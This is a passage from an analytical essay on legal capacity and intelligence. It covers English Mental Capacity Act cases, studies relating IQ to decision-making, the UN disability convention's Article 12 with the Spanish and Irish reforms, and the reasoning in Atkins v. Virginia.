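| AB | IQ 48 | Sexual relations | Lacked capacity for now: did not understand infections |
| H | IQ 64 | Sexual relations | Lacked capacity: could not use what she knew |
| TZ | Mild learning disability | Sexual relations | Had capacity |
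| E | Former medical student with anorexia | Eating and forced feeding | Lacked capacity: could not weigh the reasons for eating |

The scores do not explain these results. H scored 16 points more than AB and also lacked capacity, but for a different reason, while TZ had capacity despite diagnoses much like H's. Six contested cases are too few to establish how closely scores correlate with the ability to make decisions, and people whose capacity is obvious rarely reach court. A low score can still serve as evidence of an impairment at the last step of the test, and an assessor can use it as a sign that explanations should be simpler.

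### Where the bar comes from

How much a person needs to understand depends on the information relevant to the decision. Sexual relations require little understanding because there are few essential facts, while a complicated investment requires more because there are more facts and they are harder to connect. Serious consequences also raise the level of understanding required. In *Re T*, Lord Donaldson held that a patient needs more capacity to refuse treatment when more is at stake, and Lord Stephens agreed in *JB* that understanding the information matters even more when the consequences are grave. For example, a patient who refuses a life-saving operation has to understand that she may die.

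The standard for capacity does not rise because other people are more able, and a patient who exceeds it gains no further rights. AB needed only to understand the basic risk of infection, explained in words that suited him, although the expert in his case knew far more about infections than he would ever learn. Stephens compared JB with people who have full capacity only to stop a court from asking more of JB than of them.

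Judges can still change what the test for capacity requires, so a person's result can change even if the person doesn't. JB knew everything on Mostyn's list, so he would have passed in 2011, but he fell short once the Supreme Court confirmed that he also had to understand consent. American clinicians could also change the IQ cutoff, and they lowered it in 1973. But the judges in *JB* added a particular fact and explained why it mattered to the decision. A person can be taught a fact and then ask for a new assessment, whereas raising an IQ score above a cutoff is much harder.

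### Does the impairment requirement bring status back?

Under the Act, only someone with an impairment of the mind or brain can lack capacity, so critics argue that Parliament reintroduced the status approach. In *Achieving CRPD Compliance*, a 2014 report to the Ministry of Justice, Martin, Michalowski and colleagues imagined two people, P and Q, who are equally unable to weigh the risks of a place to live. Only P's inability comes from an impairment, so someone else can decide where P lives, while Q still makes that decision and bears the risk. They concluded that this discriminates against disabled people and recommended deleting the impairment requirement.

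Martin and colleagues found five reasons for the requirement in a Law Commission consultation paper of 1993, and rejected them all:

- **It prevents overuse of protective powers.** It does so only for people without impairments, although people with them are more exposed to such powers.
- **It brings in medical experts.** Assessors can consult experts without it.
- **It helps to draw a line, because the four abilities vary by degree.** Impairments vary by degree too, and adding an unrelated test does not make the first one more precise.
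- **It keeps detention lawful.** The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to detain people "of unsound mind", so the Commission wanted the Act to cover only people with a mental impairment. But many decisions under the Act do not involve detention.
- **It protects eccentrics.** An eccentric who can make the decision passes the functional test anyway. The requirement helps only those who cannot decide and have no impairment, and the report doubted that many such people exist.

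The last reply also weakens the case for reform. If there are hardly any people like Q, deleting the requirement would change few results, and P would still lose the right to make the decision. The requirement may also help healthy people with odd opinions before any assessment begins, by giving them a quick answer to an official who questions their capacity. But people with a diagnosis can't give that answer, and critics object to this inequality.

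The UK Supreme Court rejected a related argument in *JB* on the ground that there is no separate standard for people with disabilities. Everyone does have to understand the same things, but under the Act only people with an impairment can lose the right to make the decision if they fail to understand them.

The objection is therefore partly right. Under the Act, a diagnosis is never enough to take a decision away from someone, which is a large change from laws that put people under guardians because of a classification. But a diagnosis is still necessary. Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 uses the same four abilities without requiring an impairment. If Parliament followed that example, it could keep a separate rule for detention, where the European Convention gives the strongest reason for one.

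Parliament has not taken up the recommendation. Section 3, which sets out the four abilities, was still in force unamended on 13 August 2026. In October 2025 the government announced a consultation, planned for the first half of 2026, on a revised Code of Practice and on new safeguards for people whose care deprives them of their liberty. Until a new Code replaces the old one, assessors have to look to the judgment in *JB* for the right order of questions.

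## What studies found when they compared test scores with decision-making ability

Researchers have measured IQ and decision-making ability in the same people, so they can examine how closely the two are related, which court cases cannot show. They can test whether people with higher scores make better decisions on average, whether anyone below a certain score can make decisions, and whether everyone with a high score can.

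A correlation between test scores and decision-making ability would not by itself justify a legal cutoff at an IQ of 70. The cutoff could still needlessly take decisions away from many people below it who are able to make them, and leave many people above it who are not able to without protection.

### People with higher scores do better on average

Fisher, Cea and colleagues (2006), in *Capacity of Persons With Mental Retardation to Consent to Participate*, compared 50 adults with mild intellectual disability (average IQ 60), 50 with moderate intellectual disability (average IQ 48) and 50 first-year college students (average IQ 106). An interviewer read out a story, in 19 short paragraphs, about someone with behaviour problems whom researchers invite to join a trial of a new drug. Participants had to understand the trial, appreciate what it meant for the person in the story, reason about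 joining, and state a choice. These abilities resemble the four in the Mental Capacity Act.

The students did best on almost every question, and the group with moderate disability did worst. Verbal IQ was also related to the total consent score within the groups. Among people with mild disability the correlation was 0.47, so verbal IQ accounted for about 22% of the variation. Among those with moderate disability it was 0.37, slightly weaker than the 0.41 for daily living skills as rated by the people who ran their homes. Correlations shrink when everyone in a group has similar scores, so the link across the whole population is probably stronger.

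A newer study, *Decision-making regarding social situations in people with intellectual disability* (Fusinska-Korpik and Gacek, 2024), found the same pattern. It compared 80 vocational students with mild intellectual disability and 80 without. The students with intellectual disability scored lower at every stage of decision-making, although the size of the gap varied.

In *Capacity to make financial decisions among people with mild intellectual disabilities*, Suto, Clare and colleagues (2005) interviewed 30 people with mild intellectual disabilities (average IQ 62), 16 people from the general population (average IQ 102) and 14 "very able" people (average IQ 124) about stories in which someone faces a financial choice. Those with disabilities generally did worse, but the groups overlapped, and many people with disabilities could make at least some financial decisions of their own. People in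 all three groups had the most difficulty understanding the relevant information and reasoning with it.

A companion paper by the same team, *The relationships among three factors affecting the financial decision-making abilities of adults* (2005), examined what explained the differences among the 30 people with disabilities. Intelligence was directly related to their understanding of basic financial concepts. Those who understood the concepts better tended to have more chances to make everyday decisions, and people with more such chances were better at financial decisions. The team concluded that the role of intelligence was "only indirect". Because the team tested 30 people once, it could not tell whether practice had improved their decisions or carers had given more freedom to those who already decided well. Fisher and colleagues looked at a narrower kind of experience and found that participants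 who had consented to medical treatment before did no better in the interview.

### Many people with low scores can still decide

Most of these studies used made-up stories. In *The capacity of people with a 'mental disability'* (2000), Wong, Clare and colleagues instead assessed people whose doctors had advised a blood test. A psychiatrist judged their capacity by the Law Commission's proposed definition. Participants had to understand the test's purpose, procedure and risks, the risks of refusing, and that the choice was theirs.

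| Group | Able to decide | Unable to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Learning disability (average verbal IQ 60) | 13 | 7 |
| General population (average verbal IQ 95) | 20 | 0 |

The closest approximation to an IQ cutoff that the published figures allow is to treat the first group as below 70 and the second as above it, although a few people with learning disabilities may have scored over 70. This cutoff would have classified 27 of the 40 people correctly. The other 13 would have been denied a decision they could make. A doctor who presumed that everyone had capacity would have been right about 33 people, but would have accepted consent from seven who could not give it.

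The samples were small, so the true share of people with learning disabilities who could make this decision could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. Finding no failures among 20 people from the general population is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Whether to have a blood test is also an easy decision, and it was familiar to all but one of the participants. Wong and colleagues excluded tests with potentially grave results, such as those for HIV. Nobody refused the blood test, so the study does not show how the psychiatrist would have judged a refusal.

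The clinical trial in Fisher's study was harder to understand, and the results depended on which ability the interviewer tested. All but three of the 100 people with disabilities could state a choice. Nearly everyone with mild disability, and between 32% and 58% of those with moderate disability, scored within the students' range on understanding the research procedures, appreciating the problem of the person in the story and appreciating the consequences of joining. Almost half of the people with mild disability reached the students' range on understanding participants' protections, such as confidentiality and the right to refuse.

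Both groups did worst on understanding the purpose of the research and on reasoning about whether to join. Many participants could list the drug's side effects but did not offer them as reasons not to join. Fisher and colleagues thought this made them vulnerable to the "therapeutic misconception", the belief that a trial exists to treat the people in it. They concluded that many participants could consent to a trial with minimal risks, but that relying on their consent to a dangerous one would be unethical.

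Scoring within the students' range is a lenient standard, because the weakest student sets it. But nobody has an agreed pass mark to put in its place. In 2023 the planners of a Toronto drug trial, described in *Nabilone treatment for severe behavioral problems in adults*, chose 70% on a standard consent interview because they found no relevant standard for people with intellectual disabilities. (That 70 is a percentage of the marks and has nothing to do with an IQ of 70.)

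These studies show that an IQ of 70 is not the minimum for making a simple medical choice, because many people well below 70 could make one. There must be some level of understanding below which nobody can make a given decision, but the studies do not identify it. Wong and colleagues excluded people who could not speak, and none of Fisher's participants had a recorded IQ below 40.

### A short test that misjudged 17 people out of 63

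*The predictive validity of the MoCA-LD for assessing mental capacity in adults* (Edge and Ewing, 2019) provides the best case for using a test score. The study used the records of 63 patients with intellectual disabilities at a hospital in the East of England. Psychiatrists there had already judged that 24 could make decisions about their medical treatment and 39 could not. Hospital staff had also given each patient the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 10-to-15-minute test of memory, attention, language and planning.

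Edge and Ewing added up the eight tasks that best separate stronger from weaker performers among people with intellectual disabilities. Patients with capacity scored higher on average, and a cutoff of 13 agreed with the psychiatrists 73% of the time. The percentages in the paper work out at these numbers of people:

| Test score | Psychiatrist found capacity | Psychiatrist found no capacity |
|---|---|---|
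| 13 or more | 17 | 10 |
| Below 13 | 7 | 29 |

If the hospital had relied on the cutoff, it would have stopped seven patients from making a decision they were able to make and allowed ten to make one they were not. The first kind of error is especially hard to defend in a legal system that presumes capacity. The test was still informative, since the cutoff was 11 percentage points more accurate than guessing that every patient lacked capacity, which would have been right 62% of the time.

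The cutoff would probably do less well with other patients, because Edge and Ewing chose the one that best fitted this group. They also could not rule out bias in the psychiatrists' judgements. If a psychiatrist had seen a patient's low score before the interview, for example, the two results would agree partly for that reason. The test is also not an IQ test, so its error rate does not apply to an IQ cutoff of 70.

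Edge and Ewing recommend the test as one source of information, but not as the sole basis for judging capacity. That seems right, since on these figures about one in five patients who scored below 13 could decide for themselves.

### Help can change the result while the score stays the same

Wong and colleagues first asked people what they already knew about blood tests, then read them a simple information sheet and asked again. Nine people who had failed the first time then showed that they could decide. Three had learning disabilities, five had schizophrenia or a related illness, and one came from the general population. Breaking the sheet into smaller pieces helped the people with learning disabilities less. At each of the two later steps, one person improved and another got worse. The repeated questions may have confused those who got worse or made them doubt their first answers.

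Bailey, Willner and Dymond (2011), in *A visual aid to decision-making for people with intellectual disabilities*, tried a more active kind of help. They recruited 24 people with an average IQ of about 60 and taught half of them to compare options with coloured bars, green for benefits and red for costs. For example, to choose between £6 now and £10 in two days, a participant would lay out a green bar of six units and another of ten, cover two units of the longer bar with red for the wait, and choose the option with more green showing, which here was the £10.

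The participants then used the bars on stories about money, setting the length of each bar themselves. Bailey and colleagues counted people as weighing a decision if they justified it with at least two different kinds of reason, such as a benefit of one option and a cost of the other. The trained group did so in 58% of the stories in the early training sessions and 77% in the later ones, compared with 4% for the control group. The gains disappeared when the researchers removed the bars and returned when the researchers reintroduced them about three months later. The participants could then use the bars for choices in their own lives.

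This did not require anyone's IQ to rise. In the team's earlier studies, reasoning about money was strongly related to executive function, which includes planning, resisting impulses and keeping information in mind, but not significantly to IQ. The bars probably worked by keeping the reasons in view, so people did not have to remember them all at once.

Some of the improvement may have come from participants showing reasons they already had. Everyone in the control group could name pros and cons when asked, but they rarely used more than one to defend a choice. Participants could also change the bars if the result pointed to an option they did not want, so the study does not prove that they chose better. But an assessor can judge only what a person shows, and the bars are the kind of practicable help that the Mental Capacity Act requires. Someone who can weigh a decision using the bars should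 therefore count as able to weigh it.

Help has limits. *Ethical approach to informed consent for adults with intellectual disabilities* describes a study in which Strickler gave 21 adults up to three chances to learn about taking part in research. Only two reached a perfect comprehension score, although the law does not require one. In *I CAN-B Money Savvy!*, Adams, Ramasamy and colleagues (2025) taught adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities to shop online by checking what an item costs, whether they can afford it, whether they need it and which option is best. Only three people took part, though Florida Atlantic University (2026) calls the results impressive.

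### High scores and failed decisions

A man known as EVR had been careful at work and at home until he was 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that he then lost his work because he had become unreliable and disorganised, and went bankrupt in an ill-advised business. His long marriage ended, he quickly took up with a disreputable partner, and he had to move in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on almost all the standard tests, including intelligence tests.

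Researchers later designed tasks closer to ordinary life. In one, patients with frontal damage had a list of errands to do in a shopping centre, and they worked inefficiently and broke the rules. In others, patients with damage like EVR's had trouble drawing up a workable savings plan, and they found fewer suitable flats than healthy people did despite taking longer. These tasks leave people to organise themselves, whereas an IQ tester sets one clear question after another.

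*A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* sets out one explanation, which is that older intelligence tests measured too little fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). This can only be part of the answer, because *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* reports that, once researchers adjust for fluid intelligence, patients with frontal damage do as well as healthy people on several standard tests of executive function but still have trouble managing several tasks at once. An intelligence test that measured more fluid intelligence would therefore detect some of these patients and miss others.

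Frontal damage does not impair every kind of decision. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) asked patients with ventromedial frontal damage to choose repeatedly between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles (*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*). Their choices varied more than other people's, but they kept a consistent order of preference, so someone who preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) found less bias in a betting task among people with damage to this region than among healthy people (*Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*).

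Cases like EVR's show that a high test score does not guarantee sound practical judgement. Researchers write up such cases because they are striking, so they cannot be used to estimate how many people with high scores would fail a legal test. EVR's bankruptcy and divorce also do not prove that he lacked legal capacity, since people with healthy brains go through both.

The same patients are a problem for the functional approach. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes people with frontal injuries who struggle with everyday tasks, such as taking their medication, but deny that they need help and seem unimpaired in assessments. An assessor who only asks a man what he should do about his tablets may hear a correct answer and wrongly conclude that he can manage them. To avoid this mistake, the assessor needs to find out what happens at home, by asking his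 family or checking for unopened packets. Even then, as in H's case, the assessor has to work out whether the man cannot act on what he knows or has decided not to take the tablets.

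## The UN disability convention: legal capacity without a test of ability

Any assessment of capacity can go wrong, and a mistake may take a decision away from someone who could have made it. English judges and doctors accept that risk and try to reduce it by assessing people more carefully. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants states to stop using such assessments to decide whose choices count in law.

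### What states agreed to in Article 12

Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, adopted in December 2006, requires states to recognise that people with disabilities have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". States must also give them access to the support they may need to exercise that capacity, and provide safeguards against abuse.

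Article 12 does not mention mental capacity, so governments could sign the convention while disagreeing about whether they could keep a test of ability. *Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making* (Craigie, Bach and colleagues, 2019) reports an account of the negotiations that the human rights barrister Oliver Lewis gave at a London panel in 2018. A footnote that would have weakened the article appeared in August 2006 and was removed after campaigners lobbied against it. Lewis regards the article as a political compromise.

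In its General Comment No. 1 of 2014, the Committee read the convention strictly. It said that everyone has legal capacity "simply by virtue of being human", and that a state may not deny it because of a real or perceived deficit in mental capacity. States can still restrict it on grounds that apply to everybody, such as bankruptcy or a criminal conviction. For children, the Committee asks only that states treat those with disabilities equally with other children.

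On this reading, an IQ score is even less useful than in an English court, where it can be evidence of an impairment. The Committee also does not want access to support to depend on a capacity assessment. It calls for new indicators of who needs support but does not name any.

General comments guide states but do not bind them, and one part of Article 12 does not fit well with the strict reading. Its safeguards require that measures last for the shortest possible time and that an independent authority or court review them regularly. These limits make most sense for measures that restrict a person, although a supporter with formal powers could also abuse those powers.

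### Two objections to testing

The Committee first objects that states apply functional tests unequally to people with disabilities. Banks do not normally ask customers without a diagnosis to prove that they understand compound interest before lending them money. Even if Parliament dropped the impairment requirement from the English test, assessors would probably still test mostly people with disabilities, because those are the people whose capacity others doubt.

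Sándor Gurbai, a legal scholar on the London panel, explained why the Committee's framing of this objection matters. If discrimination law protected people only against unequal treatment because of disability, a test that applied to everyone would be indirect discrimination at most. A state could then defend it as a necessary and proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. The Committee makes that defence much harder by treating decision-making skills as a protected characteristic in their own right. Gurbai pointed out that the convention does not list them as one. He still supported the Committee, because he thought only prejudice explains why states test some adults and not others. That is a good argument against unequal testing, but a state could answer it by applying the same test to everybody.

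The second objection is that assessors presume to judge the inner workings of another person's mind. This objection is stronger for some of the abilities in the functional test than for others. AB's own remark about measles showed what he did not know, whereas the judge in H's case had to infer that she could not use her knowledge.

Some of the Committee's defenders go further. In *Legislating personhood*, the legal scholars Flynn and Arstein-Kerslake (2014) argue that making cognition a condition of personhood or legal capacity excludes people with cognitive disabilities, and that personhood should not depend on cognition at all. Scott Kim, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, told the London panel that he agreed completely that all human beings deserve equal respect whatever their abilities. But he did not see why respecting someone fully should require treating her as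 having made a decision she was unable to make.

### A tenancy, with support instead of a test

Suppose a man of 30 with an IQ of 55 wants to leave his parents' house and rent a flat. His parents expect him to fall behind with the rent. In England, anyone with good reason to doubt his capacity could ask for an assessment of whether he understands what he must pay and what will happen if he doesn't. Under the Committee's reading of the convention, nobody may make the lease depend on the result of that assessment.

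The state has to offer him support at little or no cost, and he can refuse it. He might choose his aunt to go through a plain-language version of the lease with him and help him set up automatic payments. The landlord must have a way to check that she is his chosen supporter, and others must be able to challenge her if they think she is ignoring his wishes. If she prefers a cheaper flat but he wants the one next to the railway, his choice stands, because the Committee insists on his right to take risks and make mistakes.

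He still has protection from undue influence, which the Committee recognises by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between a supporter and the person supported. If his brother threatened him into renting a flat that the brother wanted to use, the state would have to step in. Because legal capacity includes duties, the landlord could evict him, like any other tenant, for not paying rent.

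In 2015 and 2016, a pilot project in Bogotá tried to organise support of this kind for 12 adults with intellectual disabilities and 11 with psychosocial disabilities. According to *Supported Decision Making in South America*, each participant and their family drew a map of the people who could help, and participants worked on a plan for their lives. The project gives an example of such support, but with 23 participants it was too small to show whether a country could provide it to everyone who needs it.

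### When nobody can find out what he wants

Ten years later, a brain injury leaves the tenant unable to communicate in any way others can understand. His lease is about to end. He could return to the flat with carers or move to a nursing home, where he would be safer.

In *Re-thinking the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, Bartlett calls the English best-interests standard a hybrid test, because the man's wishes and values are central but not decisive. The decision-maker could therefore choose the nursing home for its safety. The Committee would replace best interests with the "best interpretation of will and preferences", which applies when significant efforts to find out what a person wants have failed. The people around the man would look at how he had lived. He left his parents' house against their advice and stayed in the flat for ten years, and this is good evidence that he would want to go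 back.

The Committee gave little guidance on how to use this standard. Donnelly (2016) complains in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act* that it also did not explain precisely what it meant by "best interests". *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’* (Skowron, 2019) traces the phrase "best interpretation" to a Canadian disability organisation, which had told the Committee that some interpretations are better than others even when nobody can be certain. Skowron argues that "best" should describe how supporters reach an interpretation as well as how accurate it is, because people change while others interpret them. For example, an aunt who asks her nephew every day whether he can really cope may create the doubt that she then reports as his.

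Kim's main criticism is that this is still substitute decision-making, because someone else chooses the rule, applies it and makes the decision, whether the rule is best interests or best interpretation. He is right that someone else decides, since the injured man will not sign the new lease himself. But the rule can change the decision, and here it could determine whether the man goes home.

Michael Bach, a Canadian disability researcher, gave the panel a different answer. He argued that a person exercises legal capacity if others can recognise an intention of theirs, even if supporters provide the understanding and planning needed to carry it out. He started with people who have profound intellectual disabilities, and rejected the idea that they would always express a clear choice if given enough time and help. His approach includes people who would fail any functional test. But the less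 a person can express, the more their supporters contribute and the harder it is for an outsider to check what the supporters do.

### A clear wish that rests on a delusion

Coma is the easier case for the Committee, because an unconscious patient expresses no wish to override. Kim's example was a delirious patient who believes that her doctors are impostors, so she does not believe their treatment could save her life and clearly refuses it. The Committee tells states to respect people's decisions even in a crisis and to abolish forced treatment, so her doctors would have to let her die because of a belief that might have passed within days.

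Skowron's broader reading might help her. He thinks that supporters should interpret a person's wishes in light of their other values even when the wishes seem plain, and this patient may always have wanted to live. But supporters who treated her for that reason would be setting aside her stated wishes because she misunderstands her situation, which is very close to what a doctor does under the functional approach.

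Lewis warned the panel that following current wishes in every case would shift harm from one group to another. Graham Morgan, who has paranoid schizophrenia, spoke from experience. He had been under a compulsory treatment order in Scotland for nine years, during which he bought a house, got divorced and signed a book contract. During an earlier crisis, he ran from hospital intending to kill himself. Nurses brought him back, and he believes he would otherwise have died. In a 2015 survey by HUG, a group of mental health service users in the Scottish Highlands, 87% of the members consulted thought people sometimes need compulsory treatment.

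One regional group cannot speak for everyone who has been through forced treatment. The Committee cites the deep pain and trauma that many describe, and Morgan conceded that there is little evidence that compulsory treatment in the community works. But his own case shows how narrow a restriction can be, since he lost control of only one decision.

Arlene Kanter, a law professor who defends the Committee, would replace mental health and guardianship laws with emergency rules that ignore disability. She argued that because people without disabilities are free to endanger themselves, the state should intervene for everyone or for no one. But legislators would have to specify which refusals doctors could override. A rule covering only refusals based on a serious misunderstanding would be a functional test for the whole population, while a rule covering every dangerous refusal would have let doctors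 amputate C's leg against his will.

People who expect a crisis can write instructions for it in advance. The Committee supports this and wants the person, rather than an assessor, to decide when the instructions take effect. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* argues that such instructions should be able to override what the person says later. This could work well for Morgan, who has written an advance statement, but not for someone whose first delirium is unexpected.

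Other international bodies are also divided. The UN's Human Rights Committee and its Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture have not accepted that states must abolish substitute decision-making. The World Health Organization has moved towards the disability committee's position. According to *Paradigm shifts in mental health legislation*, it accepted substitute decisions in 2006 but adopted a presumption of universal legal capacity in 2023. Boyle cites a 2018 review which found that every law reform body in the English-speaking world that had considered the disability committee's reading of the convention had declined to adopt it.

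### Spain stopped declaring adults incapable

Legislators in Peru (2018), Colombia (2019) and Spain (2021) rewrote their guardianship laws with the convention in mind. Spain's *Ley 8/2021, de 2 de junio* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2021) took effect on 3 September 2021. It abolished guardianship for adults, along with the extended authority that parents could hold over adult children with disabilities. Judges can no longer declare anyone incapable and can only list the acts for which a person needs support.

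Arrangements that people make for themselves, such as a power of attorney signed before a notary, come first. An informal carer, usually a relative, can also continue to provide support without a court appointment, but needs a judge's permission to make important decisions in the person's name. If these arrangements are not enough, the judge can appoint a *curador*, who normally assists the person. A *curador* may represent the person only in exceptional cases, when considerable effort has failed to establish what the person wants, and must then try to make the decision that the person would have made. This is the same standard as the Committee's "best interpretation", though the law does not use that term. Judges must review the measures at least every three years, or every six in exceptional cases.

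Five days after the law took effect, in judgment 589/2021, the Supreme Court had to decide whether to follow a person's wishes when they were clear but harmful. The man compulsively hoarded rubbish in his home, neglected himself and opposed any measures. The judges imposed support anyway, including help with cleaning the home, because they thought his disorder prevented him from seeing that he needed it. An English judge could have given much the same reason for finding that he lacked capacity.

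The position of people already under guardianship has changed slowly. Parliament gave judges until September 2024 to review every earlier ruling. It then extended the deadline to September 2027, but the extension took effect three months after the first deadline. López Barba (2025), in *El valor de las Disposiciones transitorias*, objects that legislators cannot extend a deadline that has already expired, and that the original deadline guaranteed equal treatment to people who would never have asked for a review themselves. Discapnet reports that the disability confederation Plena inclusión had lobbied for the extension because families needed more time. The amended rule also lets courts use automated tools to check whether the person has died.

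Old incapacity judgments still cause disputes. In an appeal published in the official gazette in March (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2026), the appellant argued that a registrar had misread one. The registrar had treated a man's *curadora*, his sister, as his representative, although the judgment at most empowered her to authorise what he did himself.

Evidence about the new system is mixed and mostly indirect. In Notin's *Un cambio trascendental en décadas*, disability organisations said that more people were arranging support privately through notaries, but that some judges still imposed unnecessary supervision out of habit. By contrast, Hernandez (2025) reports in *Letter to a Judge* that the emphasis on wishes creates many problems for people with severe dementia, because it is unclear what a judge can decide when a patient cannot form a judgement. She illustrates this with a single case.

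*The RECAPACITA PROJECT*, a 2025 study of 77 people with severe mental disorders, also concludes that the reform left a gap in meeting their needs. But its results raise doubts about the old system too. Judges had removed all legal capacity from 47 of these people and part of it from 30, yet the researchers found no statistically significant differences between the two groups. The first group seemed somewhat more impaired, and the sample was small enough to miss real differences. Still, anyone who wants to bring back the old procedure would have to explain why judges removed all legal capacity from some people and only part of it from others with such similar difficulties.

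### Ireland kept the test and changed what follows

Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which came into operation in 2023, keeps a functional test but provides for several levels of help. A person can appoint an assistant who explains information, or a co-decision-maker who makes decisions jointly with them. If neither is enough, a court can appoint a representative. Whoever intervenes must act for the person's benefit and give effect to their will and preferences as far as practicable. The Act does not use the English standard of best interests.

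| | Can a failed test remove a decision? | When may someone else decide? | On what basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Committee | No | When nobody can determine the person's will | Best interpretation of will and preferences |
| Spain | No | Exceptionally, when nobody can determine the person's will | What the person would have decided |
| Ireland | Yes | When the person cannot decide even with help | Will and preferences, for the person's benefit |
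| England and Wales | Yes, if an impairment causes the failure | When the person cannot decide even with help | Best interests, including wishes and values |

The differences are small for the tenant with the brain injury, since in all three countries someone else would have to deal with the lease and consider how he had lived. They matter more for a man who badly wants a flat but cannot grasp, even with his aunt's help, that he must pay for it every month. An Irish court could appoint a representative to decide about the lease. Under the Spanish statute, his supporters should act on his wishes, but the hoarding case suggests that a judge might not agree.

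## Atkins v. Virginia: low intelligence as a bar to execution

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court barred states from executing people with intellectual disabilities. If a man with an IQ of 55 commits murder, an American court may have to decide whether this rule protects him, which is a separate question from whether he can sign a lease under capacity laws. The *Atkins* rule is a status rule because it depends on belonging to a group, but it takes no legal power away from the group's members.

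### One man, two expert opinions

Around midnight on 16 August 1996, Daryl Atkins, who was 18, and William Jones abducted Eric Nesbitt, a 21-year-old airman, in Virginia. They made him withdraw $200 from a cash machine and drove him to an isolated spot, where one of them shot him eight times. Each man later testified that the other had fired. The jurors evidently believed Jones, who had pleaded guilty and agreed to testify under a deal that ruled out a death sentence for him.

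Evan Nelson, a psychologist for the defence, told the jury that Atkins was "mildly mentally retarded", the term then used for mild intellectual disability. Nelson had interviewed people who knew Atkins, read his school and court records, and given him the WAIS-III, then the current Wechsler intelligence test for adults. Atkins scored 59, which put him in the lowest 1% of the population.

The jury sentenced Atkins to death, but a misleading verdict form forced a second sentencing hearing. This time the state called its own psychologist, Stanton Samenow, who thought that Atkins was "of average intelligence, at least" and had antisocial personality disorder. Samenow had interviewed Atkins twice but not given him an intelligence test. He attributed Atkins's terrible school record to a choice not to pay attention. The two experts' estimates of Atkins's IQ differed by about 40 points, far more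 than test error could explain. The second jury, which also heard evidence of 16 earlier felony convictions, again sentenced him to death.

### The earlier rule in *Penry*

Virginia's highest court upheld the sentence because of *Penry v. Lynaugh*, a Texas case from 1989. According to Capital Punishment in Context's *Penry v. Lynaugh*, a psychologist testified that Johnny Paul Penry had a mental age of six and a half, yet the Texas courts found him competent to stand trial. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Constitution did not forbid executing people with intellectual disabilities. But it required that jurors be able to treat the disability as a reason for a lighter sentence.

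Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1989), who wrote the main opinion, refused to base an exemption on mental age, partly because using the same measure elsewhere could cost an adult with a mild disability the right to make contracts or marry if he tested at the mental age of a child. In 2000, two Virginia judges who wanted to spare Atkins relied on mental age, describing his as that of a child between 9 and 12. O'Connor later joined the majority in *Atkins*, which spared people with intellectual disabilities without relying on mental age.

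### How many states make a consensus?

The Eighth Amendment bans "cruel and unusual punishments", and the U.S. Supreme Court interprets those words by current standards of decency. It treats legislation as the best evidence of those standards. In 1989 only two states with a death penalty barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, but by 2002, 18 did. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for six of the nine justices, put less weight on the number of states than on how consistently they had moved in the same direction, even though laws that protect violent criminals are rarely popular. He added that only five states had executed anyone with a known IQ below 70 since *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989).

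Justice Antonin Scalia replied that 18 was less than half of the 38 states with a death penalty. Eleven of the 18 laws did not protect people already on death row, or people who had committed their crimes before the law took effect, so he doubted that those legislators found such executions intolerable. He was also unimpressed by the direction of change, because every death penalty statute had allowed these executions fourteen years before and the only possible change was towards banning them.

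| States counted | States barring these executions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 50, including the 12 with no death penalty | 30 | 60% |
| The 38 with a death penalty | 18 | 47% |
| The same 38, without the 11 limited bans | 7 | 18% |

Scalia had the stronger argument on this point, because the 12 states without a death penalty would not have executed Atkins, but their legislators had not expressed any view about intellectual disability. Stevens also cited opinion polls, the views of professional and religious organisations, and practice abroad. Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected that only legislation and jury verdicts should count, and pointed out that the pollsters had not disclosed how they chose their samples for any of the 27 polls.

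### Blame, deterrence and wrongful death sentences

The majority also judged for itself whether these executions served any purpose. On retribution, Stevens relied on earlier rulings that an ordinary murder does not warrant a death sentence. He argued that people with intellectual disabilities are by definition less able to reason, learn from experience and control their impulses, so they are less to blame than the average murderer and cannot deserve death either.

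Scalia answered that blame also depends on the crime. He compared a man with a mild intellectual disability who tortures someone to death with an average murderer who kills in a robbery gone wrong, and asked how anyone could know that the first was no more culpable than the second. His example is a serious problem for a rule without exceptions, because Stevens gave good reasons to think that disability reduces blame but did not prove that it always reduces blame enough to rule out execution.

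Stevens thought that the prospect of execution was less likely to deter people who act on impulse, and that exempting them would not weaken its deterrent effect on others. Scalia objected that a penalty can be worth having if it deters many, though not all, of the people it threatens. He also complained that the majority had ignored another purpose of execution, stopping dangerous people from killing again. Life without parole largely prevents this, but a prisoner can still kill in prison. New York's legislators seem to have had this in mind, since their ban did not cover murders committed in custody.

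Finally, Stevens argued that people with intellectual disabilities are at greater risk of an undeserved death sentence. They may confess to crimes they did not commit, give their lawyers less help, make poor witnesses, and seem to feel no remorse when they do. Scalia replied that the same could be said of "just plain stupid people, inarticulate people, even ugly people", and that other parts of the Constitution provide the remedy for an unfair trial.

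The argument from error is strongest against Scalia's view that juries should weigh disability case by case. As Stevens pointed out, jurors who hear about a defendant's disability may decide that he will always be dangerous, so evidence offered in his favor can make a death sentence more likely. Barring the death penalty for defendants with intellectual disabilities prevents this, while telling jurors to consider the disability more carefully would not reliably do so.

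### What the exemption leaves intact

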